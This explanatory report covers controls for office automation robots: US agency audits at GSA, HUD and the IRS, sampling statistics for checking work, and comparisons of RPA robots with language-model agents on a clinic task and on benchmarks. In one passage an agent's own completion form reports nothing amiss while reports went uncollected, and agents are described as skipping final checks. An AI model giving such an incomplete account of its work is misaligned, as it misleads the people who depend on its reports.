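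A trial run reveals silent failures only if somebody checks the records it produces. On the new invoice form, the robot with the position selector would finish its trial without an error, so the tester has to compare the saved entries with the known totals of a few test invoices. The test set should include unusual cases, such as a credit note or an invoice in a foreign currency, because an update may change a screen that isn't used for ordinary invoices.

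Advance notice of changes depends on the goodwill of the system's owner. An agency can arrange it with its own IT department, and a large customer may get it from a software supplier. One bank got its suppliers to give two months' notice of changes, but often could not get the same from the owners of external websites. The hospital had this problem with the insurers' sites. A firm has to find changes to such pages itself, for example by having the robot check every label and selector at the start of each run, before it types anything. Some pages also change during a run, so the checks on individual boxes are still necessary.

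The Community of Practice also recommends routine checks that robots still work as intended. For programmes with only a few robots, however, it says that spending heavily on maintenance is often uneconomical, because robots "should, by their nature, seldom break". A robot's own code does stay the same until somebody edits it, but the screens it uses change on other people's schedules, and a single robot that enters payments can do a lot of damage after one bad update. The amount of maintenance should therefore depend on what a robot can change, as well as on how many robots there are.

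The guide warns that the longer a robot does a task, the more likely it is that nobody remembers how to do it by hand. The firm then has no one to take over when the robot breaks, or to notice that a deposit of 1,200.00 on every invoice looks wrong. The guide recommends writing down the procedure before the robot takes over and periodically reviewing who the experts are. A firm could also have a clerk process a few invoices by hand each month, to maintain the skill and produce independent entries to compare with the robot's.

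## The United States General Services Administration's 119 robots

A rule requiring regular checks of a robot works only if the person responsible has time to do them and can see what the robot did. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for much of the United States government, had several such rules. In December 2022 it was running 119 robots and had retired another 24. Auditors found that staff had not carried out three of the required checks.

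GSA also helped write the advice that other agencies follow. It started using robots in 2018 and founded the Federal RPA Community of Practice a year later. Gerard Badorrek, GSA's chief financial officer, chaired the Community when it published its guide to controls in June 2020. His office built and ran the robots for most of the agency.

### What the federal guide recommends

The guide sets out four levels of control, depending on how many robots an agency has and how many working hours they save.

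| Level | Size of the programme | Examples of the controls added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 5 robots | A document describing what the robot does and which systems it affects |
| 2 | 5 to 20 robots | Different people to build and run each robot, and an operations plan |
| 3 | More than 20 robots | Protected central logs, error rates for each robot, and a list of all controls with an official accountable for each |
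| 4 | 5 to 10 new robots a month | A plan for testing robots that are already in use |

With 119 robots, GSA belonged at level 3 or 4. The guide is only advice, and each agency decides how much of it to follow.

The rule that different people should build, test and run a robot is meant to ensure that the script that runs every night is the one the tester and the process owner approved. The administrator who runs the robot should have no access to the place where developers write the script, and nobody should make ad hoc changes once the script is in use.

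The operations plan names the person responsible for running the robot, often called its custodian. It also states how often the robot runs and how many items it should process each time. If the plan lists about 500 invoices a night and the robot reports 40, the custodian can look for the rest before any supplier complains.

Error rates for individual robots first appear at level 3. An agency with 15 robots could therefore follow every recommendation for its level and never measure how often its robots make errors in daily use.

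### Fourteen requirements from COSO

Many private firms organise their checks around a framework from COSO, a committee of five American accounting and auditing bodies. COSO commissioned *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* (Eulerich, Gruene and Wood, 2024), which builds on interviews that Eulerich, Wood and two other colleagues held with auditors, IT specialists and others who work with robots. Firms in that research, including some of the largest in the United States, reported security weaknesses, uncontrolled growth in the number of robots, and staff forgetting how to do the automated work. One cause was that employees outside the IT department could build robots, so the usual IT controls often didn't cover those robots.

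The paper lists 14 requirements in four groups:

- Before building a robot, the firm checks whether existing software or an existing robot could do the job, whether the developers are competent, whether the robot would comply with IT rules, and whether it would affect the firm's financial controls.
- The firm restricts access to the script and has password and security policies.
- The firm keeps an inventory of its unattended robots, approves changes formally, and limits who can put a changed script into use.
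- The firm monitors the servers, handles incidents, logs departures from the robots' schedules, and keeps backups.

None of the 14 requirements includes comparing a robot's results with an independent record. The requirement about schedules comes with advice to log errors and send an alert if a run takes much longer than planned. Those measures would not have caught the robot that typed invoice totals into the deposit box, because it would have run on schedule, taken the usual time and logged no errors. The paper also recommends regular "functional and integrity tests". A firm could interpret these as including a comparison of results, but the paper does not describe one.

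The gap exists because Eulerich and colleagues assume that the firm already has strong controls outside RPA, which would normally include reconciling its accounts. But they also name reconciliation as a task that firms give to robots, and a firm that does so has to check that robot too. The requirement to identify robots that affect financial controls would cover this case, provided somebody follows it up.

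### Three checks that staff did not carry out

Unlike the guide, GSA's own security policy for robots was mandatory. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) compares the March 2020 version of the policy with what happened in practice.

The policy required baseline monitoring, which would alert managers if a robot read, wrote or moved more data than it was authorised to. GSA never developed the ability to do this. The policy also told custodians to check their robots' activity logs every week for errors in logic or processing, but programme managers told the auditors that custodians had never received access to the logs. The programme was also supposed to review each robot once a year and decide whether to approve it for continued use, but it did not complete these reviews.

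The missing log access is the simplest of the three problems and perhaps the most revealing, because any custodian who tried to do a weekly review would have discovered it on the first attempt. The policy had been in force for almost three years when GSA revised it. If the rule covered about 70 robots throughout that time, it called for more than 10,000 reviews.

Staff at the VA hospital also couldn't open their list of undelivered orders, but nobody there was responsible for emptying it. GSA's policy assigned the job to a particular group of people, who had no way to do it.

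Programme managers and staff told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic and should never have been in the policy. The auditors began work in October 2022. In February 2023 GSA published a new version of the policy, approved by its chief information security officer, that left out all three checks.

Weekly reviews of 119 robots come to 6,188 a year. At an assumed half an hour each, they would take 3,094 hours, or about one and a half full-time jobs. GSA claimed that its robots saved more than 240,000 hours a year, so the reviews would have used little more than 1% of the saving. They would have been a heavy burden only if the robots saved far less than GSA claimed.

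The managers may have had other reasons. A custodian who knows the office task may not understand a technical log, and GSA might have had to buy or build the software that baseline monitoring needs. These are reasons to train custodians, or to have software pick out unusual runs for them to read. GSA could also have reviewed only the robots that change important records.

### What the checks could have caught

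Going by their descriptions, the three checks would have caught some kinds of failure and missed others.

| Failure | Baseline monitoring | Weekly log review | Annual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot copies thousands of records it shouldn't touch | Sends an alert | Finds it within a week | Finds it up to a year later |
| The robot stops running | Probably misses it, because no extra data moves | Finds it within a week | Finds it up to a year later |
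| The robot types amounts into the wrong field | Misses it, because the volume is normal | Misses it if the log only records "done" | Finds it only if the reviewer opens finished records |

Wrong entries are the hardest to catch because the robot's volume and log both look normal. Even if GSA's staff had followed the policy perfectly, they would have needed another check, such as comparing a few finished records with the original documents.

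### The agency's reply

GSA's chief financial officer and chief information officer agreed with all seven of the auditors' recommendations but "did not entirely agree" with the finding. They objected to a warning in the background section that a robot could delete or overwrite thousands of records before anyone noticed. They said GSA's controls made this "technically impossible", because a robot could not delete or overwrite data "unless specifically programmed to do so".

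The auditors answered that the warning, which they had based on the federal guide, described a general risk and was not a finding about GSA. They did not report testing whether GSA's controls would work as the agency said. The reply also does not address mistakes in a robot's rules. A robot with such a mistake does exactly what its developer programmed, so a control that only blocks unprogrammed actions would not stop it.

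GSA defended dropping the three checks, writing that its updates to the policy "ensured bots operate securely initially and on an ongoing basis." The GSA Office of Inspector General was not persuaded, noting that GSA had removed requirements as the auditors reported that staff weren't meeting them, without first assessing which controls the programme needed.

One advantage of removing a rule that nobody follows is that the policy then describes what staff really do. A manager reading the old policy might assume that someone checks each robot weekly, and rely on those checks. But the new policy left the original risk in place, and GSA had not replaced the checks with less demanding ones that staff could manage.

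A federal web page tracking the GSA Office of Inspector General's audit, *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program*, lists four of the seven recommendations as open, including the two on monitoring and enforcement. The page is undated, so GSA may have addressed them since.

### System owners and retired robots

The auditors also checked security plans, which describe who and what can access a system and how the agency protects it. GSA's policy required each plan to list the robots that used the system. The auditors chose 20 robots, which used 16 systems, and read the plans for those systems. None met the requirement, and seven did not mention robots at all. The auditors did not choose the robots at random, so the result does not give a rate for all 21 systems that GSA's robots used.

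This matters for more than security, because a system's owner can warn a robot's operators about a new screen only if the owner knows about the robot. With a complete list in the security plan, the owner would know whom to call before an update. During the audit, GSA changed the requirement to a "suggested action", but in its reply it promised to make it compulsory again.

GSA also had no procedure for retiring a robot. It had assigned 56 custodians to the 24 retired robots, and 55 of them kept their access for longer than the 14-day limit that the auditors read in GSA's access policy. GSA replied that the policy only required someone to notify the account managers within 14 days. Seven custodians kept access for almost ten months to a robot that handled personal data such as social security numbers. Eight people still had access when the auditors asked, and the programme then removed it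 promptly. The 13 developers had kept all their access to the retired robots and the systems behind them.

The programme director said nobody had thought about retiring robots when GSA set up the programme. In June 2023 GSA introduced a 30-day limit, but only for custodians. Developers matter at least as much, because they know how the script works and the guide is meant to keep them away from live records.

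### The 240,000 hours

GSA stated in its financial report for 2020 that more than 70 robots were saving over 240,000 working hours a year. *GSA's RPA Success Story Provides a Template for Widespread Agency Adoption*, an undated trade article from GovernmentCIO Media & Research, gives programme manager James Gregory's average of about 3,400 hours for each of 75 robots, or 255,000 in total, so the two figures probably come from the same estimates. The goal had been 2,000 hours a robot, enough to free one employee for other work.

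In November 2023 the inspector general reported that GSA had not confirmed the hours saved with the people who used the robots, and called the published figure inaccurate and unreliable. GSA also had not tracked each robot's cost, so it couldn't tell whether any of them paid for itself. The auditors did not publish a corrected total, so the true saving could be large or small.

GSA appears to have fixed this part of the problem. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) concluded, after limited testing, that the chief financial officer's office had taken appropriate action on the 2023 recommendations. Those recommendations were to evaluate robots' performance with measures that an auditor could verify, and to track development costs. The review did not cover the three checks that GSA had dropped from its security policy.

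### What HUD found when somebody asked the users

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) made a similar claim, reporting 14 robots in use that saved 13,644 hours a year. Its inspector general tested the claim by interviewing staff in the offices that were supposed to be using the robots. *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023) reports seven robots in use, saving 1,015 hours a year, about 7% of the hours HUD had claimed.

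The report gives both figures for every robot, which makes it possible to see where the missing hours went.

| Robots as HUD counted them | Hours claimed | Hours found |
|---|---|---|
| 3 finished but not yet in use | 11,300 | 0 |
| 2 abandoned | 330 | 0 |
| 3 for internal billing | 1,500 | 501 |
| 6 others, which their users counted as 4 | 514 | 514 |
| Total | 13,644 | 1,015 |

One robot accounts for 9,100 of the missing hours. It was meant to summarise reports for financial audits, but HUD took about three years to build it, and by then staff had already processed the transactions by hand. The office thought the robot might save 952 hours a year if the office ever needed it.

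HUD overstated the billing robots' hours by counting one estimate three times. The office had estimated 500 hours for the three robots together, but HUD recorded 500 for each. Another robot, designed to survey grant recipients, lost part of its planned function during development. Its expected saving fell from 2,100 hours to 24, but HUD still reported 2,100.

All these errors come from estimates that the offices wanting the robots made before the robots existed, and that HUD's information office never replaced with measurements. The HUD evaluators' own figure of 1,015 is also an estimate, since it relies on what users told them. It is still much better evidence, because the users knew whether they were using the robot.

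HUD could have found the unused robots without interviewing anyone by counting each robot's runs in the logs every month, since a robot that never runs leaves no log entries. Its RPA software could store every robot's logs in one place, but nobody had made sure that it did, and neither HUD's officials nor the contractor that ran the system knew the logs were missing. HUD's information office also did not know that one robot was doing real work in an environment meant only for testing.

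### A usage log compared with contracts

The tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), used a robot to collect information from government websites about whether a company was fit to receive a contract. The IRS expected this to save 11,250 hours a year. To test that estimate, auditors at the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reconciled the robot's usage log with the list of new contracts, matching them by the nine-digit number that identifies each company (*Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement*, 2020).

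| Result of the match | Contracts |
|---|---|
| Clear match with a use of the robot | 1,096 |
| Possible match, but no distinct one | 826 |
| No match | 792 |
| Company number restricted | 60 |
| Total | 2,774 |

The IRS estimated that the robot saved 2.5 hours a contract, so the clear matches represent 2,740 hours saved. That total may be too low, because TIGTA treated the 826 uncertain contracts as if staff had checked them by hand. If the robot had handled all of them, the total saving would be 4,805 hours, still less than half of the expected figure.

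The expected saving of 11,250 hours a year was also unrealistic. At 2.5 hours per check, it would have required 4,500 checks a year, but the IRS signed only 2,774 new contracts in the 13 months that the auditors examined. Using the robot for all of them would have saved 6,935 hours. Staff also used it for some older contracts, but the IRS would have needed a great many of these to make up the difference.

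Managers had left the use of the robot voluntary because they did not want to damage morale. TIGTA recommended using it more. The auditors noted in a footnote that they had not compared the robot's accuracy with that of the manual process, but they had reviewed the tests that the IRS ran before release and found them properly documented. That evidence seems reasonable support for wider use of a robot that gathers information for a contracting officer, who can still question it. It would be much weaker support for wider use of a robot that awarded the contracts itself.

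### What a savings figure leaves out

All three agencies' figures started from the time a task takes by hand, multiplied by the number of times the robot would do it. This leaves out the time people spend reviewing the robot's logs, checking some of its results, dealing with exceptions and repairing it after screens change.

Suppose a task takes six minutes by hand and a robot takes it over. A clerk checks one result in ten, spending three minutes on each. Exceptions make up 4% of cases and take six minutes each. The custodian spends half an hour a week on the log, and a developer spends 40 hours a year on repairs.

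| Hours per year | 10,000 cases | 300 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Manual work replaced | 1,000 | 30 |
| Checking one result in ten | −50 | −1.5 |
| Exceptions | −40 | −1.2 |
| Weekly log review | −26 | −26 |
| Repairs | −40 | −40 |
| Net saving | 844 | −38.7 |

The larger robot keeps 84% of its reported saving. The smaller one takes more time than it saves, because log reviews and repairs take about as long for a small robot as for a large one. Several of HUD's robots were among the smaller ones. One of them saved 24 hours a year, so half an hour of log review each week would alone have cancelled the saving.

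The time spent on checking therefore affects which robots are worth building. An agency that leaves this time out of its estimates will approve too many small robots and then have too few staff to check them. It may also drop the checks to protect the saving, in which case some of the hours it reports as saved are hours that should have been spent on checking.

The count of hours saved also leaves out the cost of building the robot. HUD spent at least $408,238 on a robot that saved 316 hours a year. Over five years, that is about $250 for each hour saved, more than twice the $120 an hour at which the IRS valued its contracting officers' time. Another HUD robot cost at least $489,885 and would have saved 100 hours a year by emailing staff who were late with their security training. It was not yet in use, and the evaluators thought HUD's ordinary spreadsheet and email programs could have sent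 the emails.

### How many people looked after the robots

There is little good evidence on how many people a robot programme needs. None of the three agencies' audits gives the hours staff spent running, checking or repairing robots, and the figures they include measure different things.

| Agency | What the audit reports | Why it is hard to use |
|---|---|---|
| GSA | 56 custodians and 13 developers for 24 retired robots | The custodians and developers may have had other jobs, and some may have looked after several robots |
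| HUD | 2 federal employees managing the programme | Both had other duties, and contractors did most of the development |
| IRS | $340,979 for employees' salaries and travel in 2019 | It is a cost and does not separate building robots from checking them |

At $120 an hour, the IRS figure would pay for about 2,800 hours, or between one and two full-time jobs. This is a rough estimate because the sum includes travel and the employees may have earned less. The programme spent $5.1 million that year, mostly on contractors and support, with about 7% going to government employees.

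HUD's information office named staffing as its greatest difficulty. Its two employees had little training in RPA, and the department depended on a contractor whose agreement ended in March 2022. After that, according to HUD officials, its staff couldn't properly maintain robots that stopped working. With so few people, HUD could hardly have separated building, testing and running a robot as the guide recommends.

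The invoice robot that Wornow and colleagues described, with its two full-time employees, probably needed more attention than most. A robot that copies one field between two stable screens may need only a few hours a year. For planning, figures for each type of work would help a firm more than an average across such different robots, especially if they counted checking time separately.

### What the audits did not measure

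The auditors at GSA tested whether staff followed the rules. They could be confident that nobody did the weekly reviews, because the people responsible said so and had no access to the logs. They did not count wrong entries or look for harm, so the robots may have worked well throughout, or some may have made mistakes for years.

The three audits contain hardly any evidence on accuracy. In a footnote, the HUD Office of Inspector General mentions a robot that reportedly gave inaccurate results, and says the office using it might go back to doing the work by hand. The report does not say how often the robot was wrong. HUD had not kept any logs, which are themselves a control, so its evaluators could not have calculated error rates for the other robots or used them to judge whether that control was needed.

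These audits therefore do not show whether unchecked robots make many errors. The lack of reported errors is not reassuring, since the checks that might have found them did not take place.

The agencies could have measured accuracy by having a clerk redo a sample of finished cases by hand. Redoing ten invoices a week, at six minutes each, would have taken an hour. It would have caught the deposit-box mistake, which affected every invoice, in the first week. A fault that affected one invoice in a thousand would probably have gone unnoticed for about two years unless the sample had been much larger.

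## The same clinic task done by a robot and by an agent

The audits at GSA, HUD and the IRS contain hardly any error rates, because nobody had compared the robots' results with a list of correct answers. Schulz and colleagues, a Brazilian group, had such a list for a clinic task. They gave the task to a robot and to a language-model agent, ran both twice, a week apart, and counted the errors.

A breast specialist needed her patients' mammography and ultrasound reports from a laboratory's website, and had been looking up each patient and saving the reports by hand. The robot and the agent each had to read the patients' names from a spreadsheet, find each patient on the website, save every report from 2024 and 2025, and mark the patient as done. The task was harder than it sounds because letters that prepare a patient for surgery had almost the same titles as the reports, and the website listed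 some reports twice.

The list had 69 patients. Four of them were not registered with the laboratory, so neither system could find them. The other 65 had 71 reports to collect, and the website also listed 157 documents that the systems should have left alone.

The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small, cheap Google model. It chose its own clicks, but once it had opened a document, it had to call fixed code that checked the text for phrases typical of the surgery letters and then saved the file. The researchers deliberately used code instead of the model for such critical steps. An agent without this code might have done worse.

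### Five errors and sixteen

| Both rounds together | Robot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reports collected | 142 | 137 |
| Reports missed | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong documents collected | 5 | 11 |
| Other documents left alone | 309 | 303 |
| Accuracy | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

Accuracy here is the share of all 456 decisions that were right. The right decision was usually to leave the document alone, so a program that downloaded nothing would have scored 69%. The error counts, 16 for the agent and five for the robot, show the difference better.

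The two kinds of error also have different consequences. A doctor who opens a wrong document sees a letter about surgery and closes it, but a doctor who doesn't see a missed report may conclude that the patient never had the scan. The robot missed none of the reports, and the agent missed 3.5% of them.

The agent took about four hours for the 69 patients, 13 times as long as the robot's 18 minutes, but this hardly matters if the work runs overnight. The difference in cost is also small in absolute terms, at 16 cents a report. If a person paid $30 an hour spends three minutes checking a report, the check costs $1.50, eight times as much as the agent. The number of results that need checking therefore affects the total cost far more than the price of the model does.

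### A score of 100% with five reports missing

Schulz and colleagues also scored each step of the task separately. Both systems got 100% for logging in, finding the patient and "complete download", the share of registered patients for whom a system collected every expected report.

By that definition, the agent's score for the last step cannot be right. In the first round, the agent missed five reports belonging to between one and five patients, so it finished 60 to 64 of the 65 patients, or 92% to 98%.

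The paper does not explain the discrepancy. Perhaps the figure counts patients whose processing ran to the end. After each patient, the agent filled in a form with the number of reports it had downloaded and a list of any that were unavailable. If it had overlooked a report, the form would still have been complete, and the number on it would have matched the number of saved files. This is one reason not to accept an agent's own claim that it has finished.

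Schulz and colleagues conclude from the step scores that the two systems were equally reliable and differed mainly in speed and cost. A clinic that relied on this conclusion would overlook the missing reports.

The researchers could count the misses because they knew which reports each patient had. A clinic normally wouldn't know this, but a short script could provide a rough substitute. For each patient, it would count the website entries dated 2024 or 2025 with a word such as "mammography" in the title, and compare that count with the number of saved files. The website's titles were unreliable, so the counts would sometimes differ for harmless reasons, but a person would only have to check the patients whose counts differed.

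### Errors in each round

Schulz and colleagues publish full error counts only for the two rounds combined. For each round, they give the share of expected reports that the agent collected (92.96% in the first and 100% in the second), and for the other scores they give the change between rounds. This is enough to work out the errors in each round. The agent's accuracy changed by 3.51 percentage points, which is eight of the 228 decisions in a round. Since it made 16 errors in total, it made 12 in one round and four in the other. All five misses happened in the first round, so the first round had 12 errors.

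| | Robot | Agent, first round | Agent, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports missed | 0 in each round | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong documents collected | 2 in one round, 3 in the other | 7 | 4 |

Schulz and colleagues traced the robot's errors to the way it looked for reports. The website displays each report in a frame, which is a page inside the page. The robot looked in the largest frame, but this was sometimes the wrong one, and sometimes the frame had not finished loading. The researchers had first suspected the size of the browser window on the cloud server, but they ruled that out using the robot's logs. They corrected the rule for choosing the frame and saw no more of these errors in later tests.

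The paper does not report how many later tests were run. The robot collected wrong documents in both published rounds, so neither round shows that the correction worked. Before the correction, the robot wrongly saved five of the 314 documents it should have left alone. At that rate, an uncorrected robot would complete a round without an error about 8% of the time, so one clean round would be decent evidence that the correction worked, but not proof.

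However, a developer who knows the cause can deliberately slow down the frame and check whether the script waits for it, instead of waiting for the error to happen again. One such test can reveal more than a hundred ordinary downloads would, because most of those would have worked with the faulty script too.

Nobody found out why the agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second. It processed the same patients in the same batches, and the researchers had set the model to vary its output as little as possible. At least three explanations fit:

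- It may have been chance. If each of the five misses was equally likely to fall in either round, all five would fall in the same round one time in 16.
- The website may have been slow. During development, the researchers noticed that the exam lists of some patients sometimes took a long time to load. An agent that read a half-loaded list would miss reports.
- A different model may have done some of the work. The agent switched to a backup model when the main one was unavailable or over its quota, and the paper doesn't say how often this happened.

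The 11 wrong documents are also hard to explain. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the model may have misjudged the reports' content, but the fixed code was supposed to reject surgery letters whatever the model decided.

Without a known cause for the misses, there is nothing specific to correct or test. They may have stopped permanently or may come back next week, and the only way to find out is to keep checking the agent's work.

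### Testing a script and sampling an agent

A tester can check the robot on each type of case in turn. For the clinic task, these would include a patient with one report, a patient with several, a surgery letter, a report listed twice and a patient who isn't registered. The tester only has to repeat the tests when the script, the website or the documents change.

The frame error is an exception to this. The robot ran the same script on the same patients and still made two errors in one round and three in the other, probably because pages load at different speeds. A single test can miss faults that depend on timing, so the tester should repeat the important cases, including on a slow connection.

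An agent may take different steps on every run, so testing it beforehand is not enough. The supplier can also replace the agent's model with a new version. A firm therefore has to check a sample of the agent's finished work for as long as the agent runs.

The sample has to be large enough to mean something. Suppose the agent gets a share $p$ of its cases wrong, and a person checks $n$ of them. If the cases are independent, the chance that the person finds no errors is

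$$(1-p)^n$$

A high error rate makes a clean sample unlikely. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small values of $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 samples and no errors, the bound is $3/300$, or 1%. An agent that got 1% of its cases wrong would produce 300 clean samples about 4.9% of the time ($0.99^{300}$), which is what "95% confidence" means here.

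| Samples checked, no errors found | Error rate could still be up to about | Wrong invoices among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Even after 300 clean samples, a firm that processes 10,000 invoices a day could still be getting 100 of them wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a wrong invoice costs. If the sample contains one error, the bound rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, which is 1.6% for 300 samples.

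The agent missed none of the 71 reports in the clinic's second round, but by the same rule its true miss rate could still have been as high as $3/71$, or 4.2%. Its average miss rate over both rounds was 3.5%, which is below that bound, so the clean second round does not prove that the agent had improved.

The robot missed none of 142 reports, but these were the same 71 reports collected twice. Rerunning a fixed script on the same reports adds little evidence, so the upper bound on the robot's miss rate is also closer to 4.2% than to 2.1%. The better reason to trust the robot is that a developer can read its script and see what it will do with each type of report.

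### What makes a sample misleading

The rule of three assumes that the sampled cases are independent and representative of all the agent's work.

Errors that come in groups are not independent. Suppose the website is slow on one day in 20, and on those days the agent gets everything wrong, so its long-run error rate is 5%. If a clerk checks 300 cases from a single day, there is a 95% chance that the website was not slow that day and the clerk finds no errors. If the clerk instead checks ten cases a day for 30 days, the chance of missing every slow day falls to 21%. That is still well above the rule's 5%, because for this kind of error the clerk has effectively taken 30 samples, not 300.

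A sample is representative if every case had the same chance of being in it. Ordinary software should pick the cases at random, because a clerk tends to pick the ones that are quick to check. Rare types of case need their own samples. If one invoice in ten is a credit note, a random sample of 300 invoices contains about 30 credit notes, and even if all of those are right, the error rate for credit notes could still be 10%.

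The clerk should sample patients rather than saved files, opening each patient's page on the website and checking that every report there has been saved. A random selection of the saved files would turn up some of the wrong documents but never a missed report, because a missed report has no file. Similarly, a firm that checks an agent's invoice entries should start from the invoices that arrived, not from the entries in the accounts.

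The clerk who checks the agent's work can also make mistakes. Inspectors in the studies that Garza and colleagues cite had error rates of 16% to 30%. If a clerk misses one error in five, the upper bound on the agent's error rate after 300 apparently clean samples rises from the 1% given by the rule to 1.25%.

Old samples also lose their value after a new model version, a new instruction or a redesigned website, so the firm has to start counting again. At 20 samples a week, reaching 300 would take 15 weeks, so it makes sense to check many more cases in the first days after a change and fewer later. A small weekly sample is still useful for detecting problems. If the error rate rises to 2%, 20 samples a week have a 33% chance of including an error in the first week and an 80% chance within four weeks.

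### Three office tasks, with UiPath and Claude

The clinic experiment used one website and one small model, and the website's layout didn't change. Agents are supposed to cope better than robots when a page changes, so the experiment didn't test their main advantage.

An earlier comparison did include a changing page. Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025), in *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, compared robots they built with UiPath to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. They used three tasks from a practice website for RPA developers. The first was to copy employees' data from a spreadsheet into a form whose fields move after every entry. The second was to watch a share price and report when it fell below $70. The third was to read four scanned invoices and write their details into a file.

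| Task | Robot: successful runs | Agent: successful runs | Robot: time per run | Agent: time per run | Robot: development time | Agent: development time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving form | 10 of 10 | 0 of 1 | 140 s | none | 40 min | none |
| Share price | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 54 s | 110 s | 38 min | 10 min |
| Invoices | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 20 s | 203 s | 240 min | 15 min |

The agent failed on the moving form because its session froze, and refreshing the session made the agent lose track of the task. Until then it had found the right fields every time, although they kept moving. This somewhat supports the claim that agents cope with changed pages. But the robot completed all ten runs, so its selectors evidently didn't depend on the fields' positions. The robot's developer also knew in advance what kind of changes to expect, which isn't the case for most of the updates that break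 office robots.

The invoice task is the best evidence on repeatability. The agent had the same instructions every time, and four of its ten runs failed. In some of the failed runs it opened LibreOffice, an office program that it didn't need. Ten runs are too few to settle much, though. If the robot and the agent were equally reliable, a gap this large would still appear about 9% of the time. Even the robot's ten clean runs only show that its failure rate is probably below 26%. (For so few runs the rule of three is inaccurate, and gives 30%.)

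One developer needed four hours to build the invoice robot, including an hour spent correcting a mistake, but only 15 minutes to write the agent's instructions. If each failed run takes an employee ten minutes to redo, then with four failures in ten runs, the agent would use up the 225 minutes saved in setup after about 56 runs. An agent is therefore attractive for a task that comes up a few times a year, while a robot is better for a daily one. Průcha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on the basis of cost, since one run of the invoice task cost only about $0.28. They also suggest that agents may need additional verification steps. The calculation above assumes that somebody notices the failed runs.

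### Stronger models on unfamiliar screens

Newer models are much better than either of these agents. But researchers mostly test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring, and compare them with people or one another rather than with robots. The results show how often an agent finishes a task it has not seen before, the kind of task for which a firm would be least likely to have a robot.

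Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Omni*, tested nine models on 300 tasks across Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. More than half of the tasks used programs the researchers wrote themselves, so the agents had probably not seen those screens before. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 68.5% of the tasks, and people completed 77.3%. Three models beat people on Linux, but on iOS and macOS even the best results were more than 25 points below the human ones. A firm should therefore not assume that an agent that works well in its web browser will work as well in its other programs.

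The two smallest models in the test solved almost nothing, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, also a small model, collected more than 96% of the clinic's reports. The clinic task was short, and fixed code did some of the hardest parts, which probably helped a lot.

### Long tasks

Agents score lower on long tasks. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours and have 27 checkpoints on average. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that an agent either gets credit for the share of checkpoints it passes or counts as having completed a task only if it passes all of them.

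In June 2026 the best agent in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. Scores have risen quickly since. The table shows November 2026 figures from a leaderboard run by Steel.dev, a software vendor.

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's authors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
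| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, its developer |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, its developer, with changed tasks and scoring |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, its developer, on a subset of tasks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not given | 69.2% | Google, its developer, on a subset of tasks |

These rows are not strictly comparable. Claude Opus 5 completed 31.4% of the tasks in Snorkel's test but 39.6% in Anthropic's table, which Vellum, another vendor, reproduces. Google reported the best of three runs, so a firm that runs an agent once on each invoice should expect a lower score.

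If an agent passed each of a task's 27 checkpoints with a probability of 77.9%, independently of the others, it would pass all 27 about once in 1,000 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the tasks, so its errors must be concentrated in some tasks and absent from others. A firm should expect the same pattern in its own work, which is another reason to sample each type of case separately.

Tasks also get harder as they get longer. In the June tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from errors and repairing them, and they often skipped the final check of their work.

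### Short tasks, and errors in the scoring

On the original OSWorld, whose tasks take a person about two minutes, agents score close to the maximum. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, gives 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 in a single run and 90.2% for the best system. An office robot with a 10% failure rate would be useless without a check on every result. At 10,000 invoices a day, it would get 1,000 wrong, and checking a sample would only confirm the failure rate the firm already knew.

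However, some of the recorded failures come from flaws in the benchmark. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used two language models to re-examine 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two groups of people also reviewed 104 of these runs, including every one on which the models disagreed. Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the scoring program had rejected a valid answer, and in seven the task was impossible. One OSWorld task, for example, asked for the battery level of a computer that had no battery.

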